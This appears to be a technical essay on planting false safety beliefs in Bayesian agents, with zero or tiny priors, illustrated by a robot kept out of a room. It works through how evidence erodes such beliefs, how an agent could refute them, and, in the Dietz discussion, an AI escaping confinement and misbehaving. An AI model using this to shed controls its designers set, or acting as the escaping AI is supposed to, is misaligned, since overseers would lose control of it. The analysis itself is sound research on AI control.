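# Zero or small prior probability for a safety belief planted in a Bayesian agent

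## Planted beliefs, prior probabilities and Cromwell's rule

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that holds its beliefs as probabilities and uses the rules of probability to revise them as evidence comes in. Its designers choose the starting probabilities and usually try to make them accurate. A planted belief is a false belief that designers write into the starting probabilities because it makes the agent safer than the true belief would. The true statement that it contradicts is the denied proposition, or D. Designers can give D a probability of exactly zero or a very small positive one, and the resulting agents behave quite differently once evidence for D turns up.

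In an invented example, designers want a robot to stay out of a restricted room, so they make it believe that the room destroys any robot that enters. D is the statement "the room is harmless", and D is true. The robot stays out because it could not finish its work if it were destroyed, so the designers don't have to rely on a lock or on its obedience. But other robots, which lack the planted belief, go in and out, and this robot can see reports of them coming out intact.

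### How the robot takes in a report

An agent's prior for a statement is the probability it gives the statement before it takes a piece of evidence into account. Its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. A Bayesian agent gets from prior to posterior by conditioning: the new probability of a statement A, after evidence E, is

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

The agent discards every possibility in which E does not happen, then calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to possibilities in which A is true.

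Suppose the robot gives D a prior of 0.01 and treats "harmless" and "destroys every robot" as the only two possibilities. (All the numbers about the room are invented.) It then receives a report that a robot came out intact. The robot gives such a report a 50% chance of arriving if the room is harmless and a 5% chance if the room is deadly, since reports can be wrong. Then P(D and E) is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and the deadly room contributes 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.0495. P(E) is their sum, 0.0545. The posterior for D is 0.005 / 0.0545, or about 0.09, so a single report has made D about nine times as probable.

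Odds make the same calculation quicker:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Here it is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. The prior odds on D are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99, which is again a probability of about 0.09.

Now put the prior at zero. No evidence that the robot thought possible will move it, and the proof takes two lines:

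- If P(A) = 0 and P(E) > 0, then P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) ≤ P(A) / P(E) = 0.
- If P(A) = 1 and P(E) > 0, then P(not A) = 0, so P(not A | E) = 0 by the line above, and P(A | E) = 1.

Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* puts this in terms of odds: 0 to 1, times any finite likelihood ratio, is still 0 to 1. It also points out that a probability of 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log odds. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each report adds a finite amount to the robot's log odds on D, and no finite number of reports can raise them from minus infinity. Likewise, an agent that starts out short of certainty will not reach it through any finite amount of evidence of finite strength. Designers who want their robot to be absolutely sure about the room therefore have to write the zero into the prior, because showing it a lot of wrecked robots will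 not make it certain.

### Cromwell's rule

Statisticians warn against assigning a zero prior. Dennis Lindley (1980) went through the argument above in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* and noted that the usual Bayesian theory does not rule out a zero prior. An agent with one can be coherent, meaning that its probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. He still thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence", and he proposed an extra requirement. For a quantity with finitely many possible values, no value should get probability zero. For a continuous quantity, where single points have probability zero anyway, the probability density should not be zero anywhere.

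In 1980 Lindley suggested calling this Cromwell's rule, after a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's wording reads as if he were naming the rule for the first time, but *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) credits the rule to work he published in 1972, so the idea is probably older than the 1980 paper.

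In his best-known illustration, from his book *Making Decisions*, he advised leaving a little probability, even if only one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind. If the samples are a billion times more probable on a cheese moon than on a rocky one, the odds form of Bayes' rule turns a prior of one in a million into odds of about a thousand to one in favour of cheese, but leaves a prior of zero at zero.

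Cromwell's rule has an exception for logic. *Cromwell's Law*, a page on the Cambridge statisticians' site Understanding Uncertainty, reserves probability 1 for what logic can demonstrate to be true and 0 for what logic can show to be false. Lindley's example is the millionth digit of π. Most people should give a probability of 0.1 to its being a 7, but they can use 0 or 1 once a long and accurate calculation has settled the matter. Arbital mentions that some people would extend the rule even to logical facts, presumably because calculations can go wrong too. Whether the room destroys robots is an empirical question, so a designer who sets P(D) to zero breaks either version of the rule.

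Designers can also break Cromwell's rule without noticing. Lindley describes a scientist who is certain that a string of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After seeing 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives probability one half to a one in the next place, because every other bias of the coin had probability zero from the start. Spreading some probability over all the possible biases fixes that. But if the string alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the scientist sees as many ones as zeros and still predicts one half, because the new model gives no probability to each digit depending on the one before. A model that allows for such dependence can handle the alternating string but fails on an endlessly repeated 011. Each model gives zero probability to possibilities that nobody deliberately ruled out, which suggests that any robot with a simple model of the world already holds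 some beliefs as rigidly as if somebody had planted them. Lindley advised continuing to use simple models, at a probability near one, and being ready to drop them when the data look wrong.

An agent that mistakenly assigns zero probability to something will not discover the mistake by judging in advance how accurate its probabilities will prove. Lindley cites a theorem by A. P. Dawid that every Bayesian is certain of being well calibrated, meaning it is certain that, for example, about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely will happen in the long run. The fair-coin scientist is calibrated according to his own probabilities, under which 100 straight zeros were next to impossible. A second scientist with different probabilities need not agree, and if one of them assigns zero probability to something the other thinks possible, no experiment can bring them to agree. The robot's designers would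 have the same problem if they later wanted it to enter the room. With P(D) at zero, no evidence they showed the robot would change its belief, so they would have to rewrite the prior.

### Why anyone would plant a belief

A planted belief can steer an agent whatever the agent's goals are, which makes the approach attractive. Florian Dietz's forum post *controlling AI behavior through unusual axiomatic probabilities* proposed hard-coding odd probabilities about living in a simulation into an AI, so that it would look after humanity in the hope that its own simulators would treat it equally well. Dietz wanted to get around the AI's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the AI wants them and is very hard to write well.

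According to the discussion under the post, Dietz wanted an endless stack of simulators, each inside another, because an AI that believed in only one might escape its confinement, misbehave, notice that nobody had switched the simulation off, and conclude that it was free. With an endless stack, there is always another level to fear. He also maintained that the beliefs weren't really false, because nobody can check them, so his proposal is a borderline case of a planted belief. Commenters were sceptical. One warned that once the AI had learned enough about the world, its best explanations consistent with the false beliefs might be very weird. Another worried that the AI might prove an endless stack impossible, and would then either malfunction or realise that somebody had imposed the axiom on it and correct it. This second worry is a good reason to plant falsehoods about rooms, which are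 at least logically possible, and to avoid any that a clever enough agent could refute by reasoning alone.

In *an oracle standard trick*, Stuart Armstrong makes the closely related proposal that an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) should act as if nobody will ever read its answers, so it has no reason to manipulate the reader. Armstrong insists that the oracle's beliefs stay accurate and that the behaviour comes from its goals.

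### AIXI and the universal prior

Much of the theory of ideal Bayesian agents concerns AIXI, a mathematical construction that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. On each turn, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It does not know which environment it is in, so it spreads probability over all the computable ones, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program could generate. It conditions on everything it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, usually discounting later rewards. Its starting probabilities form a universal prior, which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines as any assignment of weights that gives every such environment a weight above zero, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The standard choice is 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program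 that describes the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. If one environment's shortest description is ten bits longer than another's, it gets about a thousandth of the weight.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that both AIXI and the standard universal prior are incomputable, so practical work must use approximations. AIXI is useful as a limiting case. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat Universal AI, the theory that AIXI belongs to, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

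"Above zero" is the important part of the definition for a designer with a belief to plant. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, trace it to a principle named after Epicurus, which is to discard no hypothesis that is consistent with the observations. A universal prior therefore obeys Cromwell's rule for every computable world. A program can easily simulate a building with a harmless room, so an agent with a universal prior gives D some positive probability, and a designer who insists on exactly zero has to give up universality. The designer can still make the weight on harmless-room worlds extremely small, because Leike and Hutter's weights can be anything positive and the 2 to the power −K formula is only the usual choice.

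### Zero or small

Suppose the robot outside the room now sees another robot roll out of the door without a scratch, and has no doubt about what it is seeing. This could not happen if the room destroyed every robot that entered, so the sight has a likelihood of zero under the planted belief. Cromwell's rule allows this. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) states that the rule is about probabilities, and that a hypothesis can sometimes give a piece of evidence a likelihood of zero.

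A robot that gave D any positive prior, however small, becomes certain of D in a single step, because D is the only hypothesis left. It drops the planted belief and is now right about the world. A robot that gave D probability zero had put all of its probability on the planted belief, which rules out what the robot saw. P(E) is therefore zero, and the formula for conditioning divides by zero (probability theorists call E a null event). Bayes' rule doesn't determine what this robot believes next or whether it stays out of the room. Both depend on what its designers programmed for this case, if they anticipated it.

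Reports can be false, so the robot with the zero can read a thousand of them and keep P(D) at zero, provided it finds some other way to account for them. For the robot that started at 0.01, one report raised the odds on D to 10 to 99, and a second, independent and equally strong, would raise them to 100 to 99, a little better than even. How fast the odds rise depends on how far the robot trusts reports. That trust is as much a matter of judgement as the prior is (Lindley rejected the common view that likelihoods are objective and only priors subjective), so the designers have some control over it as well. They could also start D at one in a billion instead of one in a hundred. The robot would then take longer to believe D, but with any positive prior it will eventually do so if it keeps getting reports that it counts as fresh evidence for D.

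## Deciding exactly what the prior should deny

Designers who have settled on zero still need to decide exactly which proposition to assign it to. A programmer could carry out the instruction "Give D probability zero" in several ways and end up with robots that believe quite different things. The designers can avoid this by writing D as a set of possible histories.

A history is a full record of one way things could go: what the room does to robots, what this robot does and what it observes. The prior spreads probability over histories, and a statement's probability is the total probability of the histories in which it is true. Jan Leike takes this approach in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), though his histories contain only observations. He represents the hypothesis that all ravens are black as the set of endless observation sequences in which no raven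 of another colour appears. Observations are enough in his example because an observer can see ravens, but the robot can't see from outside what the room does, so histories about the room have to record that separately.

### Three targets for the zero

The designers could put the zero on any of these sets:

- **A hidden fact:** every history in which the room is harmless, whatever the robot sees.
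- **An observable event:** every history in which the robot sees another robot come out intact, whatever the room is really like.
- **A result of the robot's own action:** every history in which this robot enters and survives.

They sound like one belief in different words, but a small table shows how far apart they are. The robot at the end of the previous section considered only two worlds. This one also considers a third, in which the room is deadly but a machine inside builds a perfect copy of each destroyed robot and sends the copy out. The copying machine is a rival explanation, meaning a hypothesis other than D that also accounts for the evidence in favour of D. The robot watches the door for one day. (The numbers are again invented, and so is the arithmetic on them.)

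| World | Prior | Prior of this world and an intact robot coming out | Prior of this world and none coming out | Would this robot survive entering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless room | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Deadly room | 0.989 | 0 | 0.989 | No |
| Deadly room with copying machine | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | No |
| Total | 1 | 0.0055 | 0.9945 | |

To deny the hidden fact, the designers delete the top row and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. The probability of seeing an intact robot falls from 0.0055 to 0.0005 / 0.99, or about 0.0005. It stays above zero because of the copying machine, so the robot can condition on seeing an intact robot as usual (a later section works out what it then believes). If the prior had left out the copying machine, deleting the top row would have reduced this probability to zero. Denying a hidden fact therefore avoids null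 events only if the remaining worlds can produce every observation that the real one can.

To deny the observable event, the designers delete the column for an intact robot coming out and rescale the whole table. The harmless room then has a probability of 0.005 / 0.9945, or about 0.005, so the robot still thinks the room might be harmless but is certain that it will never see an intact robot come out. Because the room really is harmless, a robot will come out on about half of all days. When that happens, the robot has to condition on a null event, and the designers need a separate rule for this, which another section covers. The instruction to deny the observable event is also ambiguous, because the designers could instead rescale each row separately, which would leave the harmless room with its full 0.01.

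The third target needs more care because an environment in Leike and Hutter's setup assigns probabilities to observations and rewards given the agent's actions, but not to the actions themselves. "I enter and survive" therefore has no probability that the designers could set to zero. They have to set the probability of surviving given that the robot enters. Leike and Hutter also let an environment stop producing observations, which they suggest reading as a chance that the agent dies, so the designers could specify that nothing ever follows the action "enter".

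Assigning zero to the wrong statement can also cause problems in agents that give probabilities to their own actions. Such a robot could satisfy P(I enter and survive) = 0 by being certain that it will not enter. Its probability of surviving, given that it enters, would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it would have no belief about what the room would do to it.

If the designers get the wording right, a robot that assigns zero prior probability to its own survival can still learn the truth about everyone else. It can watch a hundred robots come out, conclude correctly that the room does them no harm, and still expect to be destroyed itself. In the robot's beliefs, the harmless room in the table becomes one that is harmless to every robot but this one. This belief is strange, but it is less false than the alternatives, and nothing the robot sees from outside the room can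 contradict it.

### Absolute continuity

The condition that separates these cases is called absolute continuity. Let P be the true distribution of what the agent will observe, and Q the distribution that the agent believes in. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if Q(A) = 0 implies P(A) = 0 for every event A, so nothing that the agent considers impossible can happen. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain the condition similarly for two agents with different priors, who have to agree on which events are possible.

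The condition must cover only events the agent could observe. If it also covered hidden facts, assigning zero probability to any true one would violate it.

When the prior includes the copying machine, the robot that denies the hidden fact can meet the condition. The robot that denies the sight of an intact robot cannot, because it gives probability zero to something that happens every other day. The robot that denies its own survival meets the condition only as long as it stays outside. Its belief gives it a reason to stay out, but a motor fault could still take it inside.

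David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when the condition holds, the agent's beliefs about its future observations converge on the truth. This helps designers whose prior denies a hidden fact. If the robot's beliefs about the copying machine imply that robots come out exactly as often as they really do, it will eventually predict the traffic at the door as well as a robot with accurate beliefs would, and it will be wrong only about what happens behind the door.

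The match has to be exact, though. Suppose robots come out on two thirds of days, but the only rival explanation left in the prior is a copying machine that works on one third of days. If robots come out on 20 of the first 30 days, that record is 2^10, or about a thousand, times less probable under the rival explanation than under the truth. The record is still possible under the rival explanation, so the robot can keep conditioning, but it will always predict a one-third chance that a robot comes out.

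Leike's thesis uses two biased coins with these same odds to separate absolute continuity from local absolute continuity, a weaker condition that covers only finite records. Every finite record has positive probability under both coins, so the weaker condition holds. The full condition fails because a long-run frequency of two thirds has probability zero under the coin that lands heads a third of the time, although no agent will ever observe an infinite run. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, draw the same distinction for repeated games. If the game has finitely many rounds, absolute continuity just ensures that the players can revise their priors by Bayes' rule. With infinitely many, it also restricts events that nobody could observe in finite time.

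Designers who only want to avoid null events can therefore use the local version. They need to check that every finite record the real world could produce has positive probability in some world they have kept. If they also want good predictions, they need a rival explanation that predicts the right frequencies.

### Leaks through correlates

Even a well-placed zero on D may not keep the robot out, because its decisions can depend on other things that are correlated with D. Stuart Armstrong found this problem while looking for ways to extend an AI's good behaviour beyond the conditions that produce it. In his example, an AI behaves well given that the US president has died on a 1 April, and the designers want it to behave equally well if the president is alive. The second of six fixes he rejected was to stop the AI from conditioning on the death for any purpose. This fails because the AI can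 condition on things closely tied to the death, such as news reports, or on a combination of other events that would be almost impossible if the president were alive.

The robot's designers would have a similar problem if they denied only "the room is harmless". A room that destroys one robot in a million is not harmless, so the zero prior does not apply to it. Suppose the robot gives this nearly harmless room a prior of 0.001 and treats the deadly room as the only other possibility. As with the harmless room in the previous section, reports of intact robots are about ten times as probable if the room is nearly harmless as if it is deadly. Three independent reports raise the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1000 to 999. The robot now believes there is about an even chance that going in is almost perfectly safe, even though P(D) is still zero.

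So the designers have to deny a wider set of worlds, perhaps all those in which the room destroys fewer than 99% of the robots that enter. They would also have to consider a room that is deadly only on weekdays, or one that stopped being deadly last year.

The designers do better to assign zero to a wider set of hidden facts and leave the observations alone, provided that some world with positive prior probability can still produce those observations. If the denial is too narrow, the robot can reach nearly the same conclusion through a hypothesis the prior still allows. But denying the correlates as well (the reports, the returning robots, the full set of robots at the charging points every evening) creates null events that the robot will actually observe and cannot condition on.

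### Why a universal prior is hard to edit

All this assumes a table with labelled rows, which an agent with a universal prior does not have. Even if designers accepted that any zero makes the prior no longer universal, and deleted the harmless room, most of the room's effects would survive.

One way to define a universal prior is to feed random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program. The probability of an observation sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

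M(x) = sum of 2 to the power −(length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x.

Many programs contribute to the same sum. A programmer can add an instruction that does nothing, or calculate the same result in another order, and get a different program with the same output. Marcus Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) illustrates this redundancy by padding all the programs to a common length of l bits, which gives 2^l programs. The fraction of these consistent with x approximates the prior probability of x.

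Deleting one program removes only one term from the sum. If the next-shortest program with the same output is ten bits longer, at least 1/1024 of the deleted program's weight remains, so the designers get a small probability instead of the zero they wanted. Programs about harmless rooms and programs about copying machines can also produce identical observations. In that case they all add to the same M(x), and the programs have no labels that would let the designers distinguish the two kinds.

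Working with a list of environments and weights instead of programs doesn't help the designers. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors. The list is also redundant, because blends of environments are environments too. For example, one entry tosses a coin at the start to decide whether the room will be harmless or deadly. If the designers delete the harmless room, this entry stays on the list. Once the robot has seen another robot come out intact, the blend makes the same predictions as the harmless room would have. Leike and Hutter prove that even a weighted average of all the environments, blended with any one of them, belongs to the class. To remove every trace of the harmless room, the designers would have to delete that average as well.

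Designers can get a true zero by denying an observation, if they can specify which camera images count as an intact robot coming out. They then assign zero probability to every sequence containing such an image, whichever program produced it. But this kind of denial creates null events. Designers who want to deny a hidden fact cleanly are better off with a small, hand-built model of the world in which they know what each row means.

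### Logical inductors

A similar obstacle exists for reasoners that are uncertain about mathematics because they have limited time to think. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them every day while a slow deductive process proves more theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

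A logical inductor is non-dogmatic. If its background theory does not disprove a sentence, the probability of that sentence tends to a limit above zero. Suppose a trader starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share once the price drops below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another once it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to zero, the trader would collect endless shares for $1 in total. Because the theory never disproves the sentence, there would always be a consistent world in which every share pays out, so the trader's possible profits would have no upper bound. The definition of a logical inductor rules out unbounded profits at such a limited risk, so the price cannot tend to zero.

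The limit depends partly on how complicated the sentence is. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limit is at least C × 2 to the power −κ, where C is a positive constant and κ is the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print the sentence. This lower bound shrinks with complexity but never reaches zero, like the weights in the standard universal prior.

On any particular day, though, a logical inductor can break Cromwell's rule. The designers could set the probability of every sentence to zero on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor, because the definition allows any changes on finitely many days. They could also hold P(D) at zero for the first thousand days, but not forever. They can learn little from the theorem about how P(D) behaves between those early days and the limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*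 (2017), a shorter account, lists as a drawback that its results hold only in the limit or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how fast the probabilities converge.

To get a permanent zero, the designers can add "the room is not harmless" to the reasoner's axioms. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence produces a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. The enlarged theory disproves D, so the probability of D can go to zero without violating non-dogmatism. These guarantees assume that the theory is consistent. They no longer apply if the designers also add the robot's observations as axioms and one of them contradicts the axiom about the room.

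## Giving the denied proposition a small probability and working out how long the belief lasts

Designers who follow Cromwell's rule, or who cannot get a zero into a universal prior, will give D a small positive probability ε instead. The robot can then learn that the room is harmless, so the designers need to estimate how long that will take. The time depends mostly on the evidence that reaches the robot, because even a huge cut in ε makes the planted belief last only modestly longer.

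### The lifetime formula

Evidence adds to log odds, so designers can measure the robot's distance from even odds in bits (base-2 logarithms), where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. A robot with a small prior of ε starts about log2(1/ε) bits short of even odds, which is 19.9 bits for a prior of one in a million.

Suppose the robot keeps receiving reports that other robots that went in are either "intact" or "destroyed". A report reads "intact" with probability 0.8 if D is true and 0.2 if D is false, and the reports are independent given the state of the room. (The numbers about the room are invented, as before, and the arithmetic on them comes from no source.) An intact report multiplies the odds on D by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which adds 2 bits to the log odds. A destroyed report divides the odds by 4, which subtracts 2 bits. Since D is true, 80% of the reports read "intact", and the average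 report adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If outcomes really follow the distribution P, and Q is a rival distribution, then

KL(P, Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

It is the average amount by which one observation favours P over Q when P is true. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value. In the first section's example, an intact report had a 50% chance of arriving from a harmless room and a 5% chance from a deadly one. If the robot also counts the absence of a report as evidence, each occasion adds an average of 1.2 bits for D when the room is harmless, but only 0.7 bits against D when it is deadly.

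The lifetime is the distance to even odds divided by the average step:

expected number of reports to even odds ≈ log2(1/ε) / KL(P, Q).

If ε is one in a million, this gives 19.9 / 1.2, or about 17 reports. If ε is one in a trillion, it gives 39.9 / 1.2, or about 33. Making the prior a million times smaller adds about 17 reports. Since log(1/ε²) is twice log(1/ε), the designers have to square ε to double the belief's lifetime.

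Counting reports gives the same answer. Four to the tenth power is slightly more than a million, so the robot reaches even odds once it has seen ten more intact reports than destroyed ones. That surplus grows by 0.6 per report on average, so reaching ten takes an average of 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7, reports. The number varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 5. About one robot in nine would reach even odds in the minimum of ten reports, because its first ten would all read "intact".

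Designers can also make the belief last longer by making the robot distrust its reports. Suppose it believes that a report will read "intact" with probability 0.6 if D is true and 0.4 if D is false, while the real reports still read "intact" 80% of the time. Each "intact" report then multiplies the odds by 1.5, the average gain falls to 0.35 bits per report, and the robot takes about 57 reports to reach even odds. This prolongs the belief more than squaring ε did. But the robot would be just as slow to learn anything else from such reports, and if its model allows it to revise its view of their reliability, it will notice that they agree with each other more often than it expected.

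### The probability at which the robot goes in

Let G be what the robot gains by entering a harmless room and L what it loses if the room destroys it. Entering is worth it when P(D) × G is greater than (1 − P(D)) × L, which means that P(D) has to exceed L / (G + L). The robot therefore goes in once the odds on D pass L to G, which are even odds only if L equals G.

In the first case, a robot would save a little time, worth 1 unit, by going in, but would lose 1,000 units of future work if it were destroyed. It goes in only if its probability of surviving is above 1000 / 1001, or about 99.9%. Reaching that threshold takes 10 bits of evidence beyond even odds. With a prior of one in a million, the robot goes in after about 25 reports.

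A robot due for scrapping tomorrow loses only 1 unit if the room destroys it, while a job inside is worth 100. Its threshold is therefore 1 / 101, just under 1%. It needs 6.6 fewer bits of evidence than it would need to reach even odds, and it goes in after about 11 reports, when it is still more than 98% sure that the room will destroy it.

Both robots had the same planted belief and the same evidence, so ε and the reports alone aren't enough for a designer to work out how long the belief will last. The belief may keep a robot out on ordinary days and fail on the day when something valuable is inside. The designer should calculate with the largest gain and the smallest loss the robot is ever likely to face.

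### One decisive observation

The formula assumes that evidence comes in modest steps. If the robot sees another robot roll out intact and has no doubt about it, P(D) goes straight to 1 whatever ε was, as the first section explained. The belief then lasts only until the first such sighting. In the previous section a robot came out on about half of all days, so the belief would last two days on average, even if ε were one in a trillion.

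If the robot slightly doubts its camera, the size of ε matters again. If the sight is a billion times more probable with a harmless room than with a deadly one, it adds 30 bits of evidence for D, as much as 25 average reports. A robot that started with ε at one in a million moves to odds of about 1000 to 1 in favour of D, while one that started at one in a trillion moves to about 1 to 1000 and still thinks the room is deadly.

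Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, study a decision maker that has to find out which of several hypotheses is true. For many of their results, they cap how far any single sample can shift the log odds between two hypotheses, which rules out decisive observations. Designers could build a similar cap into the robot by giving every observation some minimum chance of being faulty, whatever the state of the room. A cap guarantees a minimum lifetime for the belief, whereas the formula gives only an average. In the example, the cap is 2 bits per report, so the robot needs at least ten reports to get from one in a million to even odds.

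### The ln(1/ε) bound

A standard result about mixtures of hypotheses limits how much a small ε can ever cost the robot in bad predictions. The robot's forecasts blend those of the two hypotheses. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of reports x if the room is harmless, and R(x) its probability if the room is deadly. The robot gives the sequence the probability

Q(x) = ε P(x) + (1 − ε) R(x).

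The second term can't be negative, so Q(x) is at least ε P(x), and ln(P(x) / Q(x)) is at most ln(1/ε).

That last logarithm is a difference in log loss. A forecaster's log loss on a report is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The robot's total log loss over all the reports exceeds that of a robot that knew the truth from the start by ln(P(x) / Q(x)). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* averages this extra loss over the sequences that a harmless room would produce. If the robot gave the truth weight ε, the expected total is at most ln(1/ε), however many reports arrive. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 in natural logarithms, or 19.9 bits.

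The lifetime formula follows from the same count of lost bits. While the planted belief holds, the robot forecasts as if the room were deadly and loses about 1.2 bits per report. After 17 reports it has lost about 20 bits, which is the limit on its total loss, so its forecasts must improve.

If the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, the limit becomes a maximum number of mistakes. Whenever the robot's best guess is wrong, the robot had given the actual observation a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves Q(x) / P(x). This ratio starts at 1 and never falls below ε. Leike's thesis concludes that the robot can make at most log2(1/ε) mistakes, which is 19 for a prior of one in a million. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly explains that a tiny prior weight makes the bound larger because the true environment contributes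 little to the forecasts at first, but that any weight above zero lets the mixture perform well eventually.

The bound holds even if the true process isn't one of the robot's hypotheses. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) derives it for data from any source, showing that the mixture's loss exceeds each component's loss by at most minus the logarithm of that component's weight. If the real room behaves slightly differently from both hypotheses, the robot will still forecast nearly as well in total as the harmless-room hypothesis does. But the bound only concerns forecasts, and a robot with a good rival explanation can forecast well without coming to believe D.

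Real systems only approximate this kind of updating, so a small ε may act more like a zero. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor whose KL divergence from the exact mixture is at most η. Its total squared prediction error in an environment of weight w is at most about 1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w). If w is one in a million, this limit is about 22 for an exact predictor, but an approximation error of just 0.001 bits raises it to about 1,100 because of the η/w term.

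But η measures average accuracy across the worlds the prior expects, and harmless rooms make up a millionth of that average. A learner that had ruled out a harmless room would score only about 0.0001 bits worse over the first 100 reports. The theorem gives an upper limit, so an approximate learner may well do better. Still, designers who train a network to imitate the Bayesian robot can't rely on the figure of 17 reports, and some may get a robot that never learns the room is harmless.

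### What the robot and its designers expect

If a designer asked the robot whether its belief about the room would last, its answer would be honest but misleading, because a Bayesian agent never expects its probabilities to drift in a particular direction.

When P(D) has reached 0.1, the robot thinks the next report will read "intact" with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. An intact report would raise P(D) to 0.31, and a destroyed one would lower it to 0.027. Weighted by the robot's own probabilities, the two results average 0.26 × 0.31 + 0.74 × 0.027, which is 0.1 again. The designers know D is true, so they give the intact report a probability of 0.8. They therefore expect the robot's next P(D) to average 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.027, or about 0.25.

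The same thing happens with any informative evidence. Let π be the agent's current probability for the true hypothesis, and let q be the agent's probability for it after the next observation. By Bayes' rule, an observation's real probability is the agent's probability for that observation multiplied by q / π. The designers' average of q is therefore the agent's average of q², divided by π. The agent's average of q is π, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The designers' average of q is therefore at least π² / π = π.

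Hart and Rinott (2022) prove a stronger version in *Posterior Probabilities* and show that P(D) continues to rise on average with each new observation, whatever the earlier ones were. A run of destroyed reports can still push P(D) down for a while.

If a robot starts by giving the room a one-in-a-million chance of being harmless, the designers are certain that it will eventually reach even odds. The robot puts the chance of this at about two in a million. One in a million comes from the possibility that the room is harmless, and nearly as much comes from the possibility that the room is deadly and a very unlikely run of false reports misleads the robot.

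Designers who track the drift can be misled if they watch the probability of only one false hypothesis. With only two hypotheses, the probability of the false one falls on average with every report. With three or more, Hart and Rinott show that a false hypothesis can gain probability at first if it is close to the truth, and that its expected probability can rise and fall many times, even in simple coin tossing. A robot that begins by thinking the room destroys nearly everyone might go through a long period of believing that it destroys one robot in three. The designers would see confidence in that milder falsehood grow and might mistake this for stability.

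If D covers many harmless rooms, as it does once designers widen the denial, the expected rise in P(D) is an average across those rooms, weighted by their priors. P(D) may not be expected to rise in the particular room that exists.

### How a faster investigator shortens the lifetime

The formula counts reports, so the lifetime in days also depends on how quickly they come:

days to even odds ≈ log2(1/ε) / (reports per day × KL divergence per report).

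If the denied proposition has a prior of one in a million, the belief lasts about 17 days at one report a day and less than two days at ten. To make it last 17 days at the higher rate, the designers would have to lower ε from 10^−6 to 10^−60, its tenth power.

Better evidence has the same effect as more evidence. Suppose the robot can point a camera at the door and get readings that are right 99% of the time. Each "intact" reading multiplies the odds by 99, so three in a row bring a prior of one in a million to almost exactly even odds. Naghshvar and Javidi explain their lower bounds on testing time by saying that the number of samples must be at least the gap between the starting and target uncertainty, divided by the largest reduction any available test can make in one step. An agent that learns to choose better tests increases that largest reduction, and its designers can't offset the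 change without rewriting the prior.

An efficient investigator would also test the planted belief directly. Naghshvar and Javidi describe a scheme by Herman Chernoff in which the agent, at each step, picks the test that best distinguishes its most probable hypothesis from the alternatives. For this robot, the most probable hypothesis is that the room is deadly.

However, the robot may not think testing is worth the cost. In Naghshvar and Javidi's set-up every sample costs 1 unit and a wrong verdict costs L. An agent should stop once its chance of error is 1/L or less, since the expected penalty is then no greater than the price of another sample. With L at 1,000 and a prior of one in a million, the robot would expect to lose 0.001 units by declaring the room deadly straight away, so it would not buy a single report. Its belief would erode only through evidence that arrives free or as a by-product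 of other work. (The next section covers beliefs that meet no evidence at all.)

### Whether to accept the erosion

The best argument for a small probability is that designers can see the failure coming. This is how the robot's log odds move on average when ε is one in a million:

| Reports received | Average log odds on D, in bits | P(D) at those log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19.9 | 0.000001 |
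| 5 | −13.9 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | −7.9 | 0.004 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 10.1 | 0.999 |

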